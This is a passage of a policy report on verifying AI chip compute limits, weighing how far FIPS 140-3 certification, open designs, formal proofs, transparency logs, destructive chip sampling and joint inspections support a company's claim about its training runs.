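Petrie and Aarne suggest that a process similar to FIPS 140-3 certification could assess the guarantee processor. For enclosures, they point to devices rated Level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating. In April 2025 they counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device.

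Those enclosures would not simply fit around an accelerator. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure would have to let the heat out without letting a probe in. A single enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but someone may have to open it when a part fails. If each of the 72 accelerators in a rack had a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be

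$$1 - 0.95^{72} \approx 0.975.$$

Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest including spare accelerators, so that a sealed rack can keep running after a few failures.

They concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say it is difficult to estimate how much a state would have to spend to break each additional device. They also want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that rivals can study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their tamper protection, probably because secrecy makes an attacker's work harder. A foreign government relying on a Level 4 certificate would therefore have to trust the test report without being able to read it or see the design.

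In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that commercial security designs would often be too weak for a treaty, because their makers had less dangerous attackers in mind and were rushing to market. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, with more funding and an international review of each design choice. They think rival states may still need to develop the enclosure together from scratch, because physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or a chip's logic.

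*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is based on an August 2024 workshop, covers a wider range of mechanisms. Hardware could measure a training job, show which accelerators are connected to each other, report a chip's location, or refuse to run without a licence. Some of this may need only new firmware that uses existing features such as secure boot. But O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem. They also want auditors to be able to evaluate a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that training produces), which limits what the hardware may disclose.

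*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and send confidential checks to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which the rules also apply to secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. Mutual verification also goes further than certification, because each state must satisfy itself about the hardware instead of accepting the other's finding.

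### Location checks in law and products

Legislators have started with the simpler problem of locating chips. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

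The act would accept site inspections, sworn company statements, or a ping, which is a signal the chip sends when it connects. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that pings were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Infobae also notes that the act would only locate chips, not disable them. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

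A verifier can make a ping harder to fake by timing it. No signal travels faster than light, so if a trusted server receives a signed answer after $t$ seconds, the key that signed it was within

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

of the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. For an answer after 10 milliseconds, that is 1,500 kilometres. But the calculation locates the key, not the accelerator. An owner who had extracted the key could leave it in a cheap computer at the approved site and ship the accelerator abroad.

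On November 30, 2026, before the law obliged it to, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Attestation of what a chip has run is also moving into products. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, on records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software and data loaded for the job. Such a record is evidence about a job the developer chose to run this way, but it can't show that there were no other jobs.

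### Which AI chips have a validation

Nvidia's H100 is the clearest case among AI accelerators. It has certificate #5446, according to Corsec. The certificate must have been issued around the end of July 2026, because atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate #5445 to July 28 and #5461 to August 5. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 had been on the list of modules in laboratory testing since February 22, 2024, so the process took about 29 months.

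That is long compared with the working life of an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Nvidia announced the H100's successor in March 2024, so by that estimate the H100 had roughly four months to a year and a half of frontier use left when it received its certificate.

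The server's main processor matters as well as the accelerators, because Nvidia's confidential computing (its system for shielding a workload from the machine's operator) relies partly on that processor.

| Part | Where it sits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | AI accelerator | Level 2 |
| AMD security coprocessor, "Turin" | Server processor | Level 1 |
| AMD security coprocessor, "Genoa" | Server processor | Level 1 |
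| Nvidia Vera security module | Server processor | Under review until at least November 6; outcome not public |
| Amazon Nitro security engine | Add-in card | Reached the final stage on June 5 |

NIST's *Certificate #5085* (2025), for the "Turin" part, shows how small a validated module can be. The module is one block within a larger chip, and its stated purpose is to run general cryptographic algorithms. It is validated at Level 3 for firmware security but Level 1 overall, and the validation covers no side-channel defences. NIST's *Certificate #4941* covers the "Genoa" part, which also supplies algorithms to a server processor. Neither description mentions attestation. The dates for Vera and Nitro come from sec-certs.

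In late November, no AMD Instinct accelerator, Google TPU or Nvidia chip appeared by name on NIST's lists of modules in testing and under review. This is weak evidence that none is being validated, because vendors choose whether to appear and may use names that outsiders would not recognise. Google, for instance, has a module in testing called "Integrated Compute Complex".

### One claim, link by link

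Suppose a company tells a regulator that "this cluster ran no training job above $10^{26}$ operations". A US executive order, since revoked, once required developers to report models trained with more than that. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, and about half as many of the 16-bit operations common in training. If a job achieves 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, reaching the limit takes

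$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days},$$

or 29 days on 100,000 chips. To support the claim, each chip would count its operations and sign the count, and the regulator would check the signatures and work out the total for each job. The conclusion depends on six links.

**A genuine device key.** The regulator has to know that each key belongs to a real chip, or the company could answer the regulator's queries with a program that imitates one. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory checks that the module generates keys and signs correctly, but not how the factory installs the seed or which keys belong to genuine chips.

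**A key never extracted.** With a chip's key, the owner can run the chip unmonitored while another computer signs low counts in its name. The attacker's cost has a fixed part $F$, for developing the attack, and a part $m$ for each chip:

$$C = F + N m$$

Hiding a job of $10^{26}$ operations over a year would take about 7,900 H100s. If the attack cost $20 million to develop and another $2,000 to carry out on each chip, the total would be about $36 million. At $50,000 per chip, it would be $415 million. The cost of attacking each chip therefore matters most to the regulator, and a FIPS 140-3 certificate gives no estimate of it. A Level 2 certificate supports little more than a claim of tamper evidence.

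**Firmware as measured.** The validation supports this link for code inside the cryptographic boundary, which the module must authenticate. But an accelerator runs a lot of other firmware. Petrie and Aarne report that an Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 small control processors, and the network card and memory system have their own code. The regulator needs to know which of these produce the count and whether the boundary encloses them. FIPS 140-3 also has no requirements for attestation yet.

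A verifier needs to know that the firmware counts operations correctly. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory has no reason to test this, because counting operations isn't cryptography. The firmware must count 8-bit and 16-bit operations as the agreement prescribes, and it must recognise which operations belong to the same training job. A company could train a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, save it, and continue the next month with another $6 \times 10^{25}$, so that each run is under the limit but the total exceeds it. A single accelerator can't detect this, because its share of a huge job looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. Detecting it requires a mechanism that tracks the data between chips and from one run to the next.

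A verifier needs to know whether the monitor counts all of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's only path for data and instructions. A monitor in the network card would be easier to add to existing servers but would capture less of the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and up to 900 with neighbouring accelerators, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. The card could fill the gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's confidential computing blocks such reads by other companies' devices. The monitor must also account for all of the chip's time. If the owner can restart the chip in an ordinary mode without monitoring, the count will miss any work done in that mode.

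A verifier needs **a complete list of chips**, because a validation doesn't show how many units a company owns. If the declared chips legitimately performed $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a model, about 800 undeclared H100s could take it over the limit within a year. They could be in another building, since Harack and colleagues assume that companies will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A complete list can also make counters unnecessary. If it shows that the cluster has only 1,000 H100s, they could perform at most about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a year, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, which is below the limit.

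| Link | Support from a FIPS 140-3 validation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine device key | Partial | Covers key generation and signing, but not the factory |
| Key never extracted | Partial | Depends on the physical level; no approved side-channel tests |
| Firmware as measured | Partial | Covers code inside the boundary, but not the attestation |
| Firmware that counts correctly | None | Counting is not a cryptographic function |
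| Counter that sees all the work | None | Depends on the design of the whole system |
| Complete list of chips | None | Covers a version, not a stock of chips |

The claim fails if any of its six links fails. A regulator who is 95 percent sure of each link can be from 70 to 95 percent sure of all six, depending on how much the failures overlap. Moving to a higher security level makes one or two of the links more likely to hold.

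### An owner with physical access

The owner of an AI cluster has the chips for years and can wait for better tools, unlike the outsiders that FIPS 140-3 names as typical adversaries. A company can update firmware after someone finds a new attack but can't easily replace the coating on 100,000 chips.

In 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive equipment to defeat the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors. Their three attacks targeted the memory bus, which connects a server's processor to its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, so a server's owner could produce attestation reports that passed verification even though the protection was absent. TEE.fail also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, which relied on the processor's attestation.

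Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia had not claimed that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering either, as Petrie and Aarne had noted that April. This position is defensible for a cloud customer, who mainly fears other customers and remote intruders and can rely on the data centre's guards. A verifier can't rely on those guards, because they work for the party being verified.

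A verifier would have had no warning of these attacks from a validation like the one for AMD's "Turin" part. The validated module has Level 1 physical security and is a block inside the processor, and the memory bus lies outside that module.

Unlike an ordinary owner, a state can build its own chip-analysis laboratory, intercept deliveries, and recruit someone at the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne expect attestation based on today's confidential computing to fail against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They still think it could be a useful stopgap between states if inspectors, intelligence agencies and other sensors are also used to look for cheating.

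### Whose certificate and whose keys

The US and Canadian governments run the CMVP, so China would have reason to hesitate before accepting its finding about an American chip, as would the US before accepting a Chinese certificate for a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicions that Dual_EC_DRBG was deliberately weakened, and say that a deliberate weakness would be even harder to spot in a physical defence than in an algorithm.

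Chinese companies use the program, but that doesn't mean the Chinese government would rely on a certificate for its own security. In November 2026, Beijing Infosec Technologies and Beijing JN TASS had security modules in laboratory testing, and a product from Alibaba Cloud had been submitted to the CMVP. The companies presumably want to sell to customers who ask for the certificate.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to produce a false report. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. They estimate that such duplication might raise the added cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

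Everyone also has to trust the maker's records of which keys are genuine. If Nvidia certified a false key, whether by mistake, through a dishonest employee or under government pressure, signatures made with that key would still verify. A foreign verifier has to consider pressure from the US government, while an American regulator has to consider Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

The debate about chip tracking shows how much outsiders depend on what the maker tells them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, the lawmaker, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia has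 not confirmed his account.

The company that owns the chips also has reason to distrust a guarantee processor. One that can read an accelerator's memory could be used for spying, and one that can shut the accelerator down could be used for blackmail or sabotage. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that outsiders be able to confirm that the design has no hidden means of surveillance or control. FIPS 140-3 has no equivalent requirement to show a distrustful owner that a module contains no backdoor.

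### The case for certification

Despite these gaps, FIPS 140-3 has a large practical advantage over the alternatives because it already exists. Accredited laboratories are testing more than 200 modules under published rules, and a chip from Beijing has to pass the same tests as one from California. Nvidia has already taken an accelerator through the process. A verifier who required a validation would at least exclude chips with broken signature algorithms, poorly justified sources of randomness or unauthenticated firmware. Laboratories are good at finding these flaws, any of which could make the rest of the verification pointless.

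A validation also gives negotiators a precise starting point, because the certificate and security policy identify a version, a boundary and a configuration. Two governments can then argue about what lies outside the boundary instead of whether a chip is "secure".

Certification is most useful to a domestic regulator. Petrie and Aarne think that the limited security of existing hardware may be enough in the domestic case, because a company would struggle to conceal a major effort to defeat the checks. The company would need engineers, equipment and thousands of altered chips, and any employee involved could report it. The regulator can also demand documents and punish false statements. The hardware therefore only has to make cheating hard to hide, and a validated chip with a well-chosen boundary may do that.

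The more ambitious designs are years away. Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace older chips in frontier development, though they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. The prototype they described in 2025 measured an accelerator's power consumption. A regulator, however, could require a FIPS 140-3 validation, at a stated level and with a stated boundary, in its next rule.

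## Evidence that can be added to a certificate

A FIPS 140-3 validation does not fully support any of the six links in a company's claim about its training runs. Other methods can fill some of the gaps, and companies already use several of these methods for commercial reasons.

### Open designs

The developers of OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the circuit description, ROM code and firmware, so anyone can search them for mistakes and backdoors. A consortium led by Google, lowRISC, Western Digital and Giesecke+Devrient has been developing OpenTitan since 2018, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks*. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first OpenTitan chip. Chromebooks with the chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google planned to use it in data centres later that year (Google, *OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

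OpenTitan's circuit description is 445,000 lines long, according to *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026), a press release from lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project. The developers run more than 40,000 tests every night and post the results on a public dashboard. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts test coverage above 90 percent. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, but the exercised parts may still misbehave in situations nobody tested.

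Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra appears to have its own FIPS 140-3 validation. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* describes the chip as designed to meet FIPS and Common Criteria requirements, which is a design goal, not a certificate. CHIPS Alliance leaves Caliptra's certification to the chip maker. At the end of November 2026, neither design was on NIST's lists of modules in testing or under review, although listing is voluntary. lowRISC gives the paperwork for a Common Criteria evaluation of OpenTitan only to members in its two more expensive tiers.

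Parts of the circuitry are also closed. A manufacturer has to add the source of randomness, the sensors, the memories and the power circuits, and these usually belong to the manufacturer or the foundry. CHIPS Alliance leaves Caliptra's analog parts and physical countermeasures to the chip maker, so two chips with identical Caliptra code may differ greatly in how well they resist laser attacks. The source of randomness is the most worrying omission, because reading the open code would not reveal a predictable substitute.

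Even a completely open design would not show what the factory made. Software turns the circuit description into a network of logic gates, engineers arrange the gates and wires into a layout, and the foundry prints the layout on silicon. At any of these steps, someone could add a few hundred gates that release a key when one particular input arrives. The published files would stay the same, and the chip would pass its ordinary tests. The Apache licence that both projects use also lets a manufacturer change the design without publishing the changes. Outsiders may struggle to obtain samples because Nuvoton does not sell its OpenTitan chips on the open market, though they could take one out of a Chromebook.

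The owner of an OpenTitan chip can take control of it and decide when to update its firmware without a second signature from the supplier. This protects a company that distrusts its supplier, but a verifier who distrusts the owner would have to use attestation to check whose firmware the chip is running.

### Laboratory attacks that others can repeat

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, describes its attacks on OpenTitan chips in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. The team etched and milled away the package, located sensitive components by the faint light they emit, measured side channels, and used lasers to inject faults. It assumed a very strong attacker with physical access, which is the right assumption for an owner under scrutiny.

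The work led to several hardening measures for future chips, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026). This suggests that the team found weaknesses, but the institute's account does not describe them. It also doesn't give the number of traces or estimate the effort an attack would take, so a verifier can't derive an attack potential from it. The institute says its laboratory site has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL7, the highest level, but that certificate does not rate OpenTitan.

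The test programs are open source, which is unusual. A laboratory in another country could run the same side-channel and fault-injection tests on its own samples, whereas FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria test reports stay confidential. Passing results would give a verifier better evidence that owners cannot easily extract a key, although new attacks may still extract one when the published tests do not.

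### Published firmware reviews

A verifier who cannot review a chip's firmware can look for a review by someone else. In 2023, the Open Compute Project started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme in which a manufacturer hires a reviewer from an approved list to examine a product's code. The manufacturer receives the detailed findings, and the public gets a short signed report. The report gives the product, firmware version, reviewer and scope of the review, and lists each unresolved flaw with a severity score.

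The short report also contains the hash of the firmware that the reviewer examined. Since a chip's attestation includes the hash of the firmware it started, a verifier can compare the two hashes to check whether the chip is running the reviewed version. A FIPS 140-3 certificate lists only version numbers, which are harder to match to an attested hash.

According to CHIPS Alliance, S.A.F.E. reviews have covered Caliptra's circuit description, ROM and firmware. In 2025, the project was still planning a review of the software kit for Caliptra's companion controller, which runs firmware specific to each chip. On an AI accelerator, the code that counts operations could well be part of that firmware, in which case the existing reviews would not cover it.

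The manufacturer still chooses and pays the reviewer, so it has an incentive to prefer a lenient one. Updates are also difficult, because changing one byte of the firmware produces a new hash that no reviewer has approved. If a manufacturer updates its firmware every month, the verifier must either wait for a new review each time or accept code that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

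Reading source code is useful only if the chip runs firmware made from that code. Compilers often produce slightly different files from the same source because they include the date or folder names. A *reproducible build* removes these differences by fixing the compiler version, the settings and everything else that affects the result. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash a chip reports. If the two match, the chip's firmware came from the published source, unless someone has tampered with the compiler.

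OpenTitan's build system manages compilers and other tools in fixed environments that the project describes as reproducible for developers. A rival government would want to confirm this by compiling the firmware on its own computers.

The manufacturer could still sign a second, secret version for one customer, and that customer's chips would accept it. A *transparency log* makes this hard to hide. It is a public list of the hashes of all signed versions, to which the manufacturer can add entries but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. For four versions with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

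$$R = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big).$$

To prove that $a$ is in the log, the operator supplies $b$ and $H(c \,\|\, d)$, and anyone can then recompute $R$. A proof for a log with $N$ entries needs about $\log_2 N$ hashes, so 20 are enough for a million versions.

A verifier would accept an attestation only if the log contained the reported hash. To get a secret version accepted, the manufacturer would have to publish its hash, and other readers of the log would ask for the matching source code. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Because an operator could show different lists to different readers, independent parties have to compare the log roots they receive, which rival governments could do easily.

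Together, these two methods provide strong evidence that a reported hash corresponds to code that outsiders can read. They do not show that the code is free of errors. They also fail if an owner has extracted the chip's key, because the owner can then sign whichever approved hash the verifier expects.

### Formal proof

A *formal proof* covers every possible input, while tests cover only some. Engineers write a precise specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code or circuit always satisfies it. If one rare input made an AES circuit release its key, random tests would almost certainly miss that input, but an attempt to prove that the circuit always computes AES would fail.

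The best-known example in software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The work took about 20 person-years. Such proofs probably take much less effort now that AI systems can write them, but large programs are still harder to specify and verify than small ones.

A root of trust suits formal proof because its most important parts are small. The ROM's signature check is a good candidate, since nobody can patch it after manufacture. A proof could also show that the firmware adds the correct amount to a counter for each operation, which a FIPS 140-3 validation does not establish. Negotiators would first have to define exactly what the chip should count.

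A proof establishes only the properties stated in its specification. Infineon's flawed RSA key generation would have satisfied a specification that required only random primes of the right length. A proof about a program's results doesn't cover timing or power use unless the specification includes them, and it applies to the design rather than the manufactured chip.

Engineers can rule out some errors without proving a whole program correct. OpenTitan's next chip, Earl Grey 2, will offer CHERI. CHERI makes the processor attach limits to each pointer (a value that holds a memory location) and block any attempt to read or write beyond them. More than half of the vulnerabilities that attackers now find with AI tools involve memory errors, according to OpenTitan (2026). The U-Boot flaws that could corrupt memory are also memory errors. Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, a programming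 language that prevents most of these errors.

### European certification after the certificate

The European Union's EUCC scheme for Common Criteria certificates has applied since February 2025 and replaces the member states' separate schemes. Its two levels are "substantial", which covers the vulnerability requirements AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high", which covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A verifier worried that a device's owner might attack it in a laboratory should look for AVA_VAN.5, because a product can reach "high" with AVA_VAN.3, which tests resistance only to much weaker attackers.

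High-grade evaluations can also provide evidence about the factory. For smart-card chips, evaluators normally inspect the sites where the manufacturer develops and produces the chip, including how it protects secrets there. They check procedures rather than every chip, but FIPS 140-3 has no comparable requirement for the place where a root of trust gets its seed.

EUCC also requires the certificate holder to keep monitoring its product for vulnerabilities after certification. When the holder learns of a possible flaw, it must analyse whether attackers could exploit the flaw and report the result to the certification body. It must also warn the holders of certificates for other products that contain the certified product. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder does not deal with the problem. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated in advance,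 which should make urgent fixes quicker to release.

EUCC's duty to warn other certificate holders addresses the kind of failure that kept Estonia from learning for months that ROCA affected its identity card. But EUCC is too new for anyone to know whether its duties speed up fixes. It would not have prevented EUCLEAK, because evaluations at AVA_VAN.5 missed that flaw. The full evaluation report remains confidential, so a government outside Europe has to accept the finding without being able to repeat the work.

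### Cutting chips open

An inspector can see what is inside a particular chip by imaging its top layer with a scanning microscope, removing that layer, and repeating this down to the transistors. According to Harack and colleagues, the images could in theory reveal the entire design, but it is unclear whether this is feasible for the most advanced chips, which have tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. They know of no technique that would reveal the entire design without destroying the chip.

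The area to be examined makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a microscope records one point every 5 nanometres, at 100 million points per second. One layer of an AI chip measuring 800 square millimetres would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{nm}^2}{25\ \text{nm}^2 \times 10^8\ \text{per second}} = 3.2 \times 10^5\ \text{seconds},$$

or almost four days. One layer of a Caliptra block, at a quarter of a square millimetre, would take 100 seconds. Inspectors could therefore image the root of trust in many chips but a whole accelerator in only a few. If they looked only at the root of trust, they would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypassed it.

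Inspectors can also reliably image a simple, single-layer chip with the much larger features of an older manufacturing process, according to Harack and colleagues. A manufacturer could therefore build the monitor as a separate chip on such a process, so that the verifier would not need to trust the accelerator's internal circuits. The separate chip would be slower and easier for an owner to disconnect than a block inside the accelerator.

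Because this kind of inspection destroys the chip, a verifier can examine only a sample. If someone has altered a share $f$ of a large fleet, a random sample of $n$ chips will contain at least one altered chip with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

With 1 percent of the chips altered and a sample of 300, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of altered chips matters a great deal:

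| Share of chips altered | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | Almost 100 percent | 36 |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore well suited to detecting a hidden training run. Hiding $10^{26}$ operations over a year would take about 7,900 H100s, or 8 percent of a fleet of 100,000, so a verifier would need to destroy only a few dozen chips to have a good chance of finding an altered one. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, even a sample of 300 would cost $9 million before laboratory work, which is a lot for a research institute but only 0.3 percent of what the fleet cost.

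Sampling offers little protection when a single altered chip is enough to cause a breach. Harack and colleagues give the example of a modified device that lets an outsider access sensitive data inside a protected group of AI chips. A random sample of 300 chips from a fleet of 100,000 would have a 0.3 percent chance of including that device.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection with 1 percent altered and a sample of 300 falls from 95 to 78 percent. If inspectors also wrongly reported one genuine chip in 1,000, a sample of 300 from an honest company would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. The two governments would need an agreed way to re-examine a suspicious chip, which is difficult once inspectors have ground it away.

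The owner must not be able to predict the sample, or it could alter only the chips outside it. It should therefore hand over the full list of serial numbers first. Each side then chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, they reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the chips. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the published hash. Inspectors must then collect the selected chips before anyone can swap them.

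Sampling can also help establish whether the list of chips is complete. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes proposals to follow random samples of AI chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge. If a company diverted many chips to a secret data centre, the diverted chips would probably include some of the tracked ones. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to account for.

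### Inspection by rivals

Rival governments will accept an inspection only if both sides trust the equipment. The host fears that the visitors' instruments will record secrets, and the visitors fear that the host's instruments will conceal violations.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors used X-ray equipment at the plant's exit to tell them apart. Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success to this kind of mechanism, and note that its development began years before the treaty was signed. American and Soviet technical teams also worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War.

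For AI chips, the equipment would include microscopes, the software that compares images with the approved layout, and any monitors installed in data centres. One way to build trust in a device is to make several identical copies of it. The visitors choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host can inspect the copies too, as long as neither side is alone with the copy in use.

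If the two sides cannot agree on a device, each could install its own. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of three network monitors, one from each side and one from a neutral party. All three would record hashes of the same traffic, but only the host's would keep the traffic itself. A mismatch between the hashes would alert everyone.

Visits to data centres should reveal few secrets, because inspectors would mostly see the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has touched the hardware. The verifier can also require each chip to answer a signed query every few seconds, so that it would notice if the owner took a chip to a laboratory for a week. This fails if the owner has already copied the chip's key.

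Chip factories are much harder to open to rivals, because an inspector who watched an advanced chip being made could learn trade secrets of the foundry TSMC or of Nvidia. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from such companies and their governments unless those secrets can be protected. Jointly producing a small, simple monitoring chip would expose less. Petrie and Aarne note that monitoring circuits spread throughout an accelerator would be harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in dedicated blocks whose design the manufacturer can publish.

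IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a prototype of such hardware in the open. This is small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre, but it would pay only for a demonstration. Manufacturers would still have to turn the prototype into a product, and rival governments would have to agree on how to inspect it.

### Cost, disclosure and repeatability

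A foreign verifier has to consider how much each kind of evidence costs, what it requires the manufacturer to reveal, and whether the verifier could repeat the check instead of relying on someone else's result.

| Evidence | Cost | What the manufacturer must reveal | Can a foreign verifier repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | High to develop, low to read | Circuit description and firmware, but not the foundry's parts | Yes, for the published parts |
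| Open laboratory tests | Moderate; needs a specialist laboratory | Samples and test firmware | Yes |
| S.A.F.E. review | Moderate, for each version | Source code, to the reviewer | Only if the source is public |
| Reproducible builds and a log | Low once in place | Source code, to anyone who rebuilds it | Yes |
| Formal proof | High to write, low to recheck | Code, specification and proof | Yes, for the design |
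| EUCC evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 | High | Design documents and samples, to the laboratory | No |
| Destructive sampling | High; destroys chips | Layout for comparison | Yes, on other chips |
| Joint inspection | Very high; needs years of preparation | Access to sites and shared equipment | Yes, by taking part |

The checks that a foreign verifier can easily repeat all concern code and designs. Checking the silicon means destroying chips, and the resulting images of the circuitry are of little use without a layout to compare them with. Foundries and chip designers guard those layouts closely, so a verifier may get the layout of a small security processor long before that of a whole accelerator.
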